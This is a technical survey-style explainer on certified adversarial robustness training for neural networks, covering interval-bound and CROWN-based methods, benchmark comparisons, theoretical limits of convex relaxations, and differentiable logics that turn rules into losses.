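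Training must increase ε gradually because intervals widen from layer to layer, and at the full ε they can become enormous in a large untrained network. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, networks that started at the full ε of 0.4 never exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the score a network gets by answering "1" every time.

Computing interval bounds takes about two extra passes through the network. For a small MNIST network, one round through the training images took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for adversarial training. This speed let Gowal and colleagues train larger networks and tune them more thoroughly. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they raised certified accuracy from 21.8% to 32.0%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no permitted change alters the answer. Interval bounds alone were enough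 to certify 31.6%, so training had adapted the network to them almost completely.

Clean accuracy fell to 49.5%, from 83.3% with ordinary training. However, PGD could make the ordinarily trained network misclassify every test image.

### Tighter bounds at the last step

CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses intervals for the hidden layers and a more precise method, CROWN, for the output. CROWN encloses each ReLU between straight lines and follows those lines back to the input. In the two-pixel example, h₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and on that range the line 0.75h₂ + 0.075 never falls below ReLU(h₂). The first neuron is always positive, so a₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂. The margin is therefore at least

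(x₁ − x₂) − 0.75(x₁ + x₂ − 0.7) − 0.075 = 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ + 0.45.

This is lowest at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.05. So CROWN-IBP proves the original network robust without changing its weights.

The loss has the same form as before but uses these tighter bounds instead of the interval bounds. As ε ramps up, however, training moves from CROWN-IBP bounds towards plain interval bounds, with a parameter β setting the mix. Interval bounds are looser, but they can give gradient descent a smoother loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that the best final β on CIFAR-10 was close to zero at ε = 8/255 and higher at 2/255.

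### Losses that give up the guarantee

To lose less clean accuracy, more recent methods aim for something between the adversarial loss and the verified loss.

SABR, from 2023, computes interval bounds on a smaller box inside the permitted region. PGD finds an attack point, and the training program places the small box around it, shifting the box if needed to keep it inside the region. The loss is L, computed with the interval bounds for that box. In the example, PGD raises x₂ to 0.3. A box half the full size, centred at (0.6, 0.25) with a radius of 0.05, contains this point. On this box, a₁ is at least 0.25 and a₂ is at most 0.25, so the bound on the margin is 0.

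MTL-IBP, from 2024, averages the two losses directly:

α × verified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss.

With α = 0 this is adversarial training and with α = 1 it is pure IBP. The size of the box has the same effect in SABR. The table gives each method's result for the two-pixel image.

| Loss computed from | Limit on the margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified image | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| PGD attack (here also the true worst case) | 0.1 | 0.644 |
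| CROWN-IBP | 0.05 | 0.668 |
| SABR, half-size box | 0 | 0.693 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | none | 0.694 |
| IBP | −0.1 | 0.744 |

The SABR and MTL-IBP losses are above the true worst-case loss in this example, but they are not guaranteed to be. Suppose PGD fails and stays at the unmodified image. With a box one tenth of the full size, SABR computes a margin of at least 0.26, although the true minimum over the permitted region is 0.1. MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.573, below the true 0.644. These losses are unsound, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust.

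The final guarantee does not depend on the training signal, because a separate verifier proves it after training. The verifier usually uses branch and bound. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, much as Reluplex does, and computes tighter bounds for each. An image counts towards certified accuracy only if the verifier completes the proof within the time limit.

### How much the newer losses improved

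Each of these methods has many settings, such as the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up and the weight α, and most publications report one hand-tuned combination. This makes the methods difficult to compare, because a method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy or the reverse. CTBench, a 2025 benchmark and software library, tuned several methods systematically, but only for certified accuracy.

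Kaulen and colleagues compared whole ranges of trade-offs instead. For each method and benchmark, they ran three automated searches of 100 trials each on a standard seven-layer network, using fast incomplete verifiers to estimate certified accuracy. The searches kept every network that no other network of the same method beat on both accuracies. They then verified the networks with the best trade-offs using α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. For some methods, this final step took more than 1,000 hours.

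The table compares CTBench's networks with counterparts that Kaulen and colleagues chose from these ranges. Tiny ImageNet is a harder dataset with 200 classes. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Method | CTBench: clean | CTBench: certified | Retuned: clean | Retuned: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 69.18 | 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 76.33 | 60.94 |
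| | SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 80.15 | 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 79.87 | 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 | 32.59 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 | 35.34 | 56.06 | 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 | 19.82 | 32.12 | 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 | 22.14 | 30.82 | 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 | 20.96 | 42.10 | 27.42 |
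| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 27.73 | 39.75 | 30.67 |

Mixing attacks with bounds clearly helps at the two smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP beat plain IBP by more than 8 points in certified accuracy and 10 in clean accuracy. Another SABR network from the same search reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy. SABR tends to do best when clean accuracy matters most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy matters most.

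At 8/255, by contrast, certified accuracy stays near 35% for every method, and plain IBP has the highest retuned figure in the table. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reached 32.0% certified and 49.5% clean accuracy with plain IBP on a different network. The retuned IBP network is only 3.3 and 1.5 points better, respectively.

Some of the apparent progress came from better tuning. CROWN-IBP gained almost 9 points of clean accuracy at 2/255 with no change to the method. The gradual shift from clean to verified loss through κ, which later work had dropped, mattered a good deal for both older methods.

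The figures in the table are probably also too high. Certified-training researchers commonly choose their settings on the same test images they report results on, and Kaulen and colleagues did so too, to allow comparison. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The trade-offs were worse for every method across the whole range at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance on new images. Part of the drop could also come from training on fewer images. The proofs are unaffected, since each one concerns a particular image.

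### Learning from a teacher that cannot be certified

Adversarially trained networks have much better clean accuracy than certified ones, but verifiers can prove little about them. Two 2026 methods use an adversarially trained network as the teacher in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns to match the teacher's outputs or internal values as well as the correct labels.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the teacher's and student's features, the values just before the last layer. It starts from CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that averages margins instead of losses, and adds a penalty for the squared distance between the teacher's features on the unmodified image and the student's features under perturbation. It mixes the student's features at the attack point with their interval limits and uses whichever end of the resulting range is further from the teacher's value.

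On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, averaged over six training runs. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by about a point, but the change in certified accuracy was well within the variation between runs. The 2/255 teacher was the network for which the verifier had proved only 1.2% of images robust, so the student's provable robustness came from the interval terms in its own loss, not from the teacher.

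Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, work on the outputs instead. Their method, AD-CERT, has the loss

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on x, student on the attacked x) + α × verified loss.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. Minimizing it trains the student to give the same probabilities on the attacked image as the teacher gives on the unmodified one.

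The KL term replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP and sets a finite target for the margin, whereas cross-entropy with a fixed label keeps falling as the margin grows. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the KL term is lowest when the margin between them is log(0.8/0.1), about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother, though they do not test that explanation separately.

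They did test whether the attack is needed. A CIFAR-10 student that imitated its teacher only on unmodified images, with no verified loss, withstood AutoAttack at 2/255 on 30.72% of test images, compared with 72.41% for the teacher. A student that imitated the teacher on attacked images reached 73.62%.

The verified loss can have a very small weight, α. On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried eight values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05. As α fell, clean accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

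| Benchmark | AD-CERT: clean | AD-CERT: certified | CC-Dist: clean | CC-Dist: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 | 65.08 | 81.59 | 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 | 35.84 | 55.18 | 35.05 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06 | 28.19 | 43.86 | 27.61 |

Each method's developers obtained these results with their own settings. AD-CERT has slightly higher certified accuracy, and CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues also ran both methods with the same teacher and settings, and AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 5.4 points higher (65.20% against 59.80%). But those settings had been chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist had done almost 5 points better with De Palma's settings and teacher. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

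The same problem affects AD-CERT's lead over the older methods, since Melis and colleagues compared it mostly with CTBench's figures. Against the retuned networks, AD-CERT still leads by about half a point of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at both radii, but it loses its lead on Tiny ImageNet. There, retuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.67% of images at almost the same clean accuracy as AD-CERT, and one retuned SABR network, with 40.61% clean and 28.86% certified accuracy, beats AD-CERT on both measures without a teacher. The 300-trial searches did not include either distillation method, so it is still unknown how much a teacher helps when all methods are tuned equally.

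## Why do looser bounds often train better networks, and how far can bounds go?

Experiments have often favoured training with the loosest bounds, even though tighter bounds can prove more about a given network. In the two-pixel example, CROWN-IBP proved the classifier robust as it stood, while interval bounds could do so only after its weights changed. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small network on MNIST at ε = 0.3 with several kinds of bound, using the same kind for the final proofs. Interval training gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, while training with CROWN, which is much tighter, gave 70.2%. Consistent with these results, De Palma notes that researchers usually train with intervals and keep the tighter methods for verification afterwards.

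### Boxes and triangles

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The graph of a ReLU is not convex because it has a bend, and an exact verifier has to handle the two sides of the bend separately. A convex relaxation replaces the graph with a convex region that contains it. The bounds are sound because the region includes every input-output pair the ReLU can produce, but they are looser because it also includes pairs the ReLU cannot produce.

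The choice of region matters only for an unstable ReLU, one whose input v can be either negative or positive. Let v lie between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and let y = ReLU(v). The interval relaxation is a rectangle:

l ≤ v ≤ u and 0 ≤ y ≤ u.

It keeps the range of y but discards how y depends on v. The triangle relaxation keeps more:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The triangle's two lower sides follow the ReLU, and its upper side joins the endpoints of the graph. No smaller convex region contains the graph. For l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle's area is 0.5 and the rectangle's is 2.

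Keeping both lower sides for every neuron can make the number of constraints grow exponentially with depth. CROWN therefore keeps the upper side and only one lower side, which is y ≥ v if u > −l and y ≥ 0 otherwise.

### Jumps and sensitivity

If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, it can prove everything the looser one can, so its best certified accuracy over all possible weights is at least as high. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that the problem must lie in how training searches for weights, and they identify two causes.

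First, some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Take the network y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. If w is just below zero, CROWN bounds the ReLU below by 0, which gives a lower bound of 1 on y. If w is just above zero, CROWN bounds the ReLU below by x + w instead, and the lower bound on y becomes w. The bound on y drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes zero, although the true minimum is 1 on both sides.

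Suppose we minimise this bound by gradient descent, starting at w = 0.15 with a learning rate of 0.1. The slope is 1, so w moves to 0.05 and then to −0.05. There the bound is 1, far worse than at the start, and the slope is zero, so w stays there.

The second cause is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. As the first layer's weights move a distance δ in a fixed direction, an interval bound is piecewise linear in δ. CROWN bounds contain the fraction u/(u − l), where u and l also depend on the weights. Each layer builds new fractions from earlier ones, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials in δ. For a network with three hidden layers of 100 nodes, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues allows a degree of up to 18 million. Such functions can have many poor local minima.

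The table adds two more relaxations. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between parallel lines. hBox uses the rectangle for unstable ReLUs but tracks exact relationships through the other operations. CROWN-IBP appears here without its usual gradual move to interval bounds. The tightness score summarises how much each relaxation can prove about one ordinarily trained network, and higher means tighter. The last two columns give certified accuracy in percent.

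| Relaxation | Tightness | Free of jumps? | Low sensitivity? | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | out of memory |

Intervals performed best in five of the six combinations of dataset and network that Jovanović and colleagues tested. But the relaxations they compared differ in several ways at once, so the results cannot isolate any one cause.

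They came closer in another experiment, which loosened interval bounds by widening the input range of every ReLU by up to 2 at each end. The amount of widening jumped as the range shifted, and a setting controlled how often it jumped while keeping overall tightness about the same. Certified accuracy on MNIST was 78.3% with the fewest jumps and 11.3% with a thousand times as many, which is again the score for a constant answer. Always widening by the full 2, with no jumps, gave 73.4%, so a few jumps did less harm than the extra looseness.

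Jovanović and colleagues also modified the tighter relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity. None of the modified versions beat plain intervals, and fixing one property often damaged another.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, kept the tight bounds and changed the loss. They replace the loss at weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

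L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + σz),

where z is random noise from a standard normal distribution and σ sets how far the average reaches. This turns a jump into a slope. In the one-weight example with σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound has a minimum near w = 0.17 and rises on both sides. Gradient descent from 0.15 now settles there, where the original bound is 0.17 instead of 1.

Balauca and colleagues prove that smoothing the loss removes all its jumps and makes its local minima less sharp, provided the loss does not grow extremely fast. But σ needs careful tuning. On a small network, σ = 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

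Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so researchers estimate its slope in two ways. The first, PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), draws random changes to the weights and compares the loss after adding and after subtracting each one. It doesn't use the slope of the bound, so it also works with bounds that gradient descent cannot handle. But it needs 256 evaluations of the loss per step, and these cover only a few of the possible directions.

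The second, RGS (randomised gradient smoothing), averages the ordinary slopes at two nearby points and is up to 40 times faster, but it can miss a jump. In the one-weight example, the ordinary slope is always 0 or 1, so the average can't be negative, even though the smoothed bound has a slope of about −3.5 at w = 0.

The next table gives certified accuracy in percent for one small network, with the same complete verifier throughout.

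| Benchmark | Intervals, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | Intervals, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

With PGPE, CROWN beats intervals in every row, which supports the explanation of Jovanović and colleagues. But ordinary interval training still performs best overall at the larger radius on each dataset.

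RGS made it possible to train somewhat larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network reached 54.91% certified accuracy with CROWN and RGS, compared with 53.81% for MTL-IBP, the mixture of attacks and interval bounds described earlier. A wider version reached 59.34%, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP. Even without smoothing, CROWN reached 53.16% on the first network, almost 8 points above plain intervals, so the paradox is far from universal and appears most strongly at large radii. The seven-layer networks with the record results are still too large for this approach because CROWN bounds take too long to compute at every training step.

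### One function, two networks

Better optimisation can find a provable network only if one exists. Whether a relaxation succeeds depends on how a network computes its function, as well as on the function itself. Take the function that is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 from there on. Two networks that compute it are

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, interval bounds on the first network run from −1 to 2. The bounds on the second run from 0 to 1 and are exact, because the outer ReLU cuts off everything above 1.

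*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) uses this kind of clipping to prove that interval bounds can be made as tight as desired. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any positive error δ, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the region. The proof divides f into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps, clipped so that the interval error in a slice cannot exceed its height. Only a few slices, near the true minimum and maximum, contribute error.

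*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem from ReLUs to most common activation functions. It also showed that the theorem gives no practical way to build networks, because the construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient general construction exists, even when the starting point is a robust network.

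### Three points that intervals cannot fully prove

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a limit using a dataset of three points on a line. The points −2, 0 and 2 are labelled negative, positive and negative, and the sign of the network's output gives the label. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a network can in principle be robust at every radius below 1. But there is no ReLU network, of any size or shape, for which intervals can prove all three labels at every radius below 1.

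The proof starts from the fact that a network robust at all these radii has a positive output between −1 and 1 and a negative output just outside, so by continuity its output is exactly 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two points on a line, interval analysis of some smaller range strictly between them gives bounds that include that output. Interval analysis of some range inside −1 to 1 therefore gives bounds that include 0, so it cannot prove that the output is positive there.

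Interval bounds are loose for the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes 1 − |x|. For x between −r and r, the network's true minimum is 1 − r, but the interval lower bound is 1 − 2r. Interval bounds can therefore prove the positive label only for r below 0.5.

This is compatible with the 2019 theorem, because each radius r below 1 has its own provable network even though no single network works for all of them. At r = 0.9, for example, the true minimum of 1 − |x| is 0.1, so interval bounds within 0.05 of the true values are tight enough to prove the label, and the theorem guarantees that a network with such bounds exists. A different network works for r = 0.99.

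Mirman and colleagues offer their result as an explanation for the low certified accuracy on images. This claim seems too strong, because the image benchmarks require proofs only at one fixed radius, which is well short of the boundary between classes as far as anyone can tell. For such tasks, the 2019 theorem suggests that accuracy is low because the networks are too small or because training fails to find the right weights.

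Their second theorem does apply at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced 2 apart on a line with alternating labels. For any radius α up to 1, intervals cannot prove a one-hidden-layer network robust on 2/α + 5 (rounded up) or more such points, which is nine points when α = 0.5. Each change of label requires neurons that bend the function, and their combined weight makes the intervals too wide near one end of the line. Networks with one hidden layer can still classify these points robustly, and adding a second hidden layer makes interval proofs possible.

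### Tighter relaxations have limits too

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which piecewise-linear functions can be encoded by a ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every input box. For functions of one input, interval bounds can be exact for every monotonic function but not for every convex one. CROWN-style and triangle bounds can be exact for both kinds. Triangle bounds are also exact for more of the networks that encode the same function, so training has more networks to choose from. A convex function with ten bends has 1,024 encodings of one standard form, and triangle bounds are exact for all of them, whereas CROWN with its ReLU lower bound fixed at zero is exact for only one network of a similar form.

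With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails to give exact bounds for max(x, y) in its natural encoding, y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y between 0 and 1, the upper side of the triangle gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x + y + 1)/2. This bound reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1.

Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network avoids this problem. Near a suitable point on the line x = y, every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line. There they reduce the whole network to a single ReLU plus a linear term without loosening the triangle bounds, and this simpler form has the gap. Since the triangle is the tightest relaxation of a single neuron, the result covers all methods that relax neurons one at a time. It rules out only exact bounds, so the 2019 theorem still allows bounds arbitrarily close to exact. The failure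 is surprising because max(x, y) never falls when an input grows, so evaluating it at two corners of the box gives its exact range.

Multi-neuron relaxations enclose several neurons together and so track how they depend on one another. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that these relaxations also have a barrier. In their example, the first layers map a square of inputs onto a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The next layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum over this shape is 1. But any convex region that contains both spike ends also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the value is 0. The relaxation of the later layers cannot remove that point, so the lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the output makes the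 error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several layers together does not help in general. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, and any size of error, Mao and colleagues construct a network whose bounds are off by at least that much. They insert many layers that copy their input, so that no group of jointly relaxed layers connects the first part of the network to the second. They checked all their proofs in Lean. The theorem does not show how often this problem arises in trained networks.

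Splitting the input avoids this problem. In the example, a verifier can separately treat the inputs that lead to the triangle and to each spike. Each of the three sets is convex and has an exact minimum of 1, so the overall bound is exact. In the worst case, branch and bound needs no more cases with multi-neuron relaxations than with single-neuron ones.

Every ReLU network can also be rewritten as an equivalent one on which the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The proof adds clipping layers set to the true minimum and maximum, so building the new network requires already knowing the exact bounds. For some functions, such as max(x, y), it is enough to use a relaxation that considers the ReLU together with both of its layer's inputs. This relaxation also finds that ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which gives the correct maximum of 1. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations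 for this reason, but they leave practical algorithms to future work.

### Bounds over very long inputs

In networks that read text word by word, a small loss of precision can grow at every step. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied models that carry a state h from word to word. In Mamba and similar models, each component of the state follows h ← a·h + u, with a between 0 and 1. Given ranges for a and u, interval bounds lose no further precision from step to step. If the update rotates the state, however, interval bounds must enclose each rotated box in a larger upright one. In one example, the true state shrinks by a factor of 0.85 per step while the interval box grows by a factor of about 1.2. Disks keep their shape under rotation, and bounds that use them stay finite.

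Even where intervals fit the model, training on short texts can hide a weakness. Suppose a component updates its state by h ← a·h + (1 − a)·u, with u between −1 and 1 and a = 0.9999. Starting from h = 0, the state stays within about ±0.05 after 512 words, but its bounds approach ±1 as the text grows. Training can therefore lower a robust loss on short texts by making the component react more slowly, without making it safe on long ones.

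Xie and Alanwar address this with a loss based on bounds that hold for any number of copies of a passage placed before the text. They tested it on small two-layer classifiers of film reviews, where an attacker may replace words with synonyms. Models based on minGRU, a simplified recurrent network, reached 83.7% clean accuracy, and for 72.2% of reviews the bounds proved the correct answer regardless of the number of copies. These models also had a limit on how long they could remember, which makes the guarantee easier to achieve, but similar models did nearly as well without it. The same combination of loss and memory limit reduced Mamba's clean accuracy to below 78% in two of three training runs.

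## Can a logical rule be turned into a loss, and does a low loss mean the rule holds?

Certified training has mostly been used for one kind of specification, that the correct class keeps the highest score. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) describe requirements with more structure. For one classifier, mistaking a man for a boy is more acceptable than mistaking him for a bicycle. A collision-avoidance network may advise any of four turns when an intruder is dangerously close, but not "clear of conflict". Such rules contain "and", "or" and "not", which have no slope for gradient descent to follow. A differentiable logic replaces these words with numerical operations, which turns the rule into a loss that gradient descent can lower.

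### One rule, several translations

Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothes and shoes. One rule that researchers have tested on it requires a picture of a garment to score at least as high for its correct class as for any kind of footwear. For a picture of a dress, and with only two kinds of footwear, the rule is

sandal ≤ dress and sneaker ≤ dress,

where each word stands for the network's score for that class. Suppose the scores are 3 for dress, 5 for sandal and 4 for sneaker. Both parts then fail, the first by 2 and the second by 1.

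**DL2** (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics), from 2019, represents truth by 0 and falsehood by positive numbers. If A and B have losses a and b, its main rules, as listed in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), are

x ≤ y becomes max(x − y, 0),

A and B becomes a + b,

A or B becomes a·b.

The sum is zero only if both losses are zero, and the product is zero if either one is. The dress rule gets a loss of 2 + 1 = 3, with a slope of 1 for each shoe score, so gradient descent lowers both scores. DL2 has no general operation for "not", because a loss of 0 does not show by how much a statement holds. Instead, the translation moves "not" inward to the comparisons, so "not (x ≤ y)" becomes "y < x". "If A then B" becomes "(not A) or B".

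**Fuzzy logics** use degrees of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For positive x and y, *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) gives "x ≤ y" the degree 1 − max((x − y)/(x + y), 0). The two parts of the dress rule then have degrees 0.75 and 0.86. In Gödel logic, "and" is the minimum, "or" is the maximum and "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A, so the whole rule has degree 0.75 and a loss of 0.25. The minimum depends only on the sandal score here, so the sneaker score gets no gradient. Product logic multiplies the two degrees, so both scores get a gradient.

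**Quantitative Linear Logic** (QLL), from 2026, translates x ≤ y as x − y, without cutting it off at zero. A negative loss means that the comparison holds with room to spare. With losses on this scale, the exact translation of "and" is the maximum and that of "or" is the minimum, but the maximum again gives a gradient to only one part. QLL therefore smooths both with a function called log-sum-exp:

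A and B becomes (1/p)·log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)),

A or B becomes −(1/p)·log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)),

not A becomes −a.

The number p is the hardness. As p grows, the two formulas approach the maximum and the minimum. For the dress rule, "and" gives 2.31 with p = 1 and 2.00 with p = 5. The slope of "and" with respect to a is e^(pa)/(e^(pa) + e^(pb)). With p = 1, the slope is 0.73 for the sandal score and 0.27 for the sneaker score, so the worse violation gets more of the correction but the other still gets some.

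A fourth kind of loss comes from signal temporal logic (STL), a language for rules about how signals change over time. It also uses the whole number line. If the parts have losses ℓᵢ and the largest of them, M, is positive, its "and" is

M·Σe^((1+ν)tᵢ) / Σe^(νtᵢ), with tᵢ = (ℓᵢ − M)/M,

where ν acts like the hardness p. The next table also covers a case in which both parts hold, with scores of 3 for dress, 2 for sandal and 1 for sneaker. Each pair of slopes gives sandal first and sneaker second.

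| Logic | Both parts fail: loss | Slopes | Both parts hold: loss | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Gödel | 0.25 | 0.09, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.08, 0.09 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| STL, ν = 1 | 1.70 | 0.78, 0.14 | −1.27 | 1.12, 0.07 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 2.31 | 0.73, 0.27 | −0.69 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 2.00 | 0.99, 0.01 | −1.00 | 0.99, 0.01 |

The zeros on the right are a problem even though a satisfied rule needs no correction. Training also uses the rule loss to search for nearby inputs that break the rule, and a slope of zero gives that search no direction.

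In QLL, "if A then B" requires B to be at least as true as A, which differs from the everyday meaning. Its loss is b − a, where a and b are the losses of A and B. If A holds by 5 (a = −5) and B by only 1 (b = −1), the implication has a loss of 4 and counts as broken, even though A and B are both true.

### Semantic loss

A separate approach starts from probabilities. Suppose a network outputs a probability for each of several yes/no labels, and a program draws each label at random accordingly. Semantic loss measures how likely the drawn labels are to satisfy the rule. Up to a constant factor, Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, define it as

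−log(probability that the drawn labels satisfy the rule).

For example, faces 1 and 6 of a die are opposite each other, so a photograph that shows three faces shows exactly one of these two. If the network gives face 1 a probability of 0.9 and face 6 a probability of 0.4, the chance of drawing exactly one is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the loss is 0.54. Gradient descent mainly lowers the probability of face 6, whose slope is 1.38, and slightly raises that of face 1, whose slope is −0.34. (The loss takes for granted that the output labelled "6" really responds to sixes.)

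Semantic loss depends only on which combinations of labels satisfy the rule, so equivalent ways of writing the rule always give the same loss. In DL2, by contrast, writing a condition twice doubles its loss. But calculating semantic loss directly requires summing over every combination that satisfies the rule, out of 2ⁿ possible combinations for n labels.

A low semantic loss means that labels drawn independently from the network's predicted probabilities are likely to satisfy the rule. Suppose the rule requires at least one of ten labels, and the network gives each a probability of 0.3. At least one label appears in 97% of draws, so the loss is only 0.03. But a program that reports only labels with a probability above 0.5 would report none and break the rule.

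### No "and" has every desirable property

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, set out properties that a good "and" should have for learning. It should be idempotent, so that "A and A" has the same value as A. Progress on any one part should also always improve the total, a property they call shadow-lifting. Logicians also expect "and" to be associative, so that the grouping of the parts makes no difference.

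No operation on the real numbers can have all three properties. Write a ∧ b for the combined value, and let c = a ∧ b. Then

a ∧ c = a ∧ (a ∧ b) = (a ∧ a) ∧ b = a ∧ b = c.

Idempotence also gives c ∧ c = c, so a ∧ c and c ∧ c are equal. If the operation strictly increases with its first input, a must equal c. But then a ∧ b = a for every b, so the operation ignores its second input. Varnai and Dimarogonas require a positive slope only where all the inputs are equal, and the conflict arises even then.

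Every differentiable logic therefore lacks at least one of the three. The comparison below combines results from Affeldt and colleagues with those in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022), and adds QLL. Łukasiewicz and Yager logic are also fuzzy logics.

| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting | Other weakness |
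|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no | no gradient once the rule holds |
| Łukasiewicz, Yager | no | yes | no | can rate a false rule as fully true |
| Product | no | yes | yes | no gradient once the rule holds |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes | no general "not"; no gradient once the rule holds |
| STL | yes | no | yes | some slopes can be negative |
| QLL | no | yes | yes | inexact near the boundary |

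In Łukasiewicz logic, a rule can get a perfect score even when it doesn't hold. The logic's "or" adds the two degrees of truth and caps the sum at 1, so two comparisons that are each half true, and therefore both false in the ordinary sense, make the "or" fully true.

STL's shadow-lifting is guaranteed only for equal inputs. If the sandal part fails by 2 and the sneaker part holds by 1, the slope for the sneaker score at ν = 1 is −0.08, so a training step would raise the sneaker score, which should stay low.

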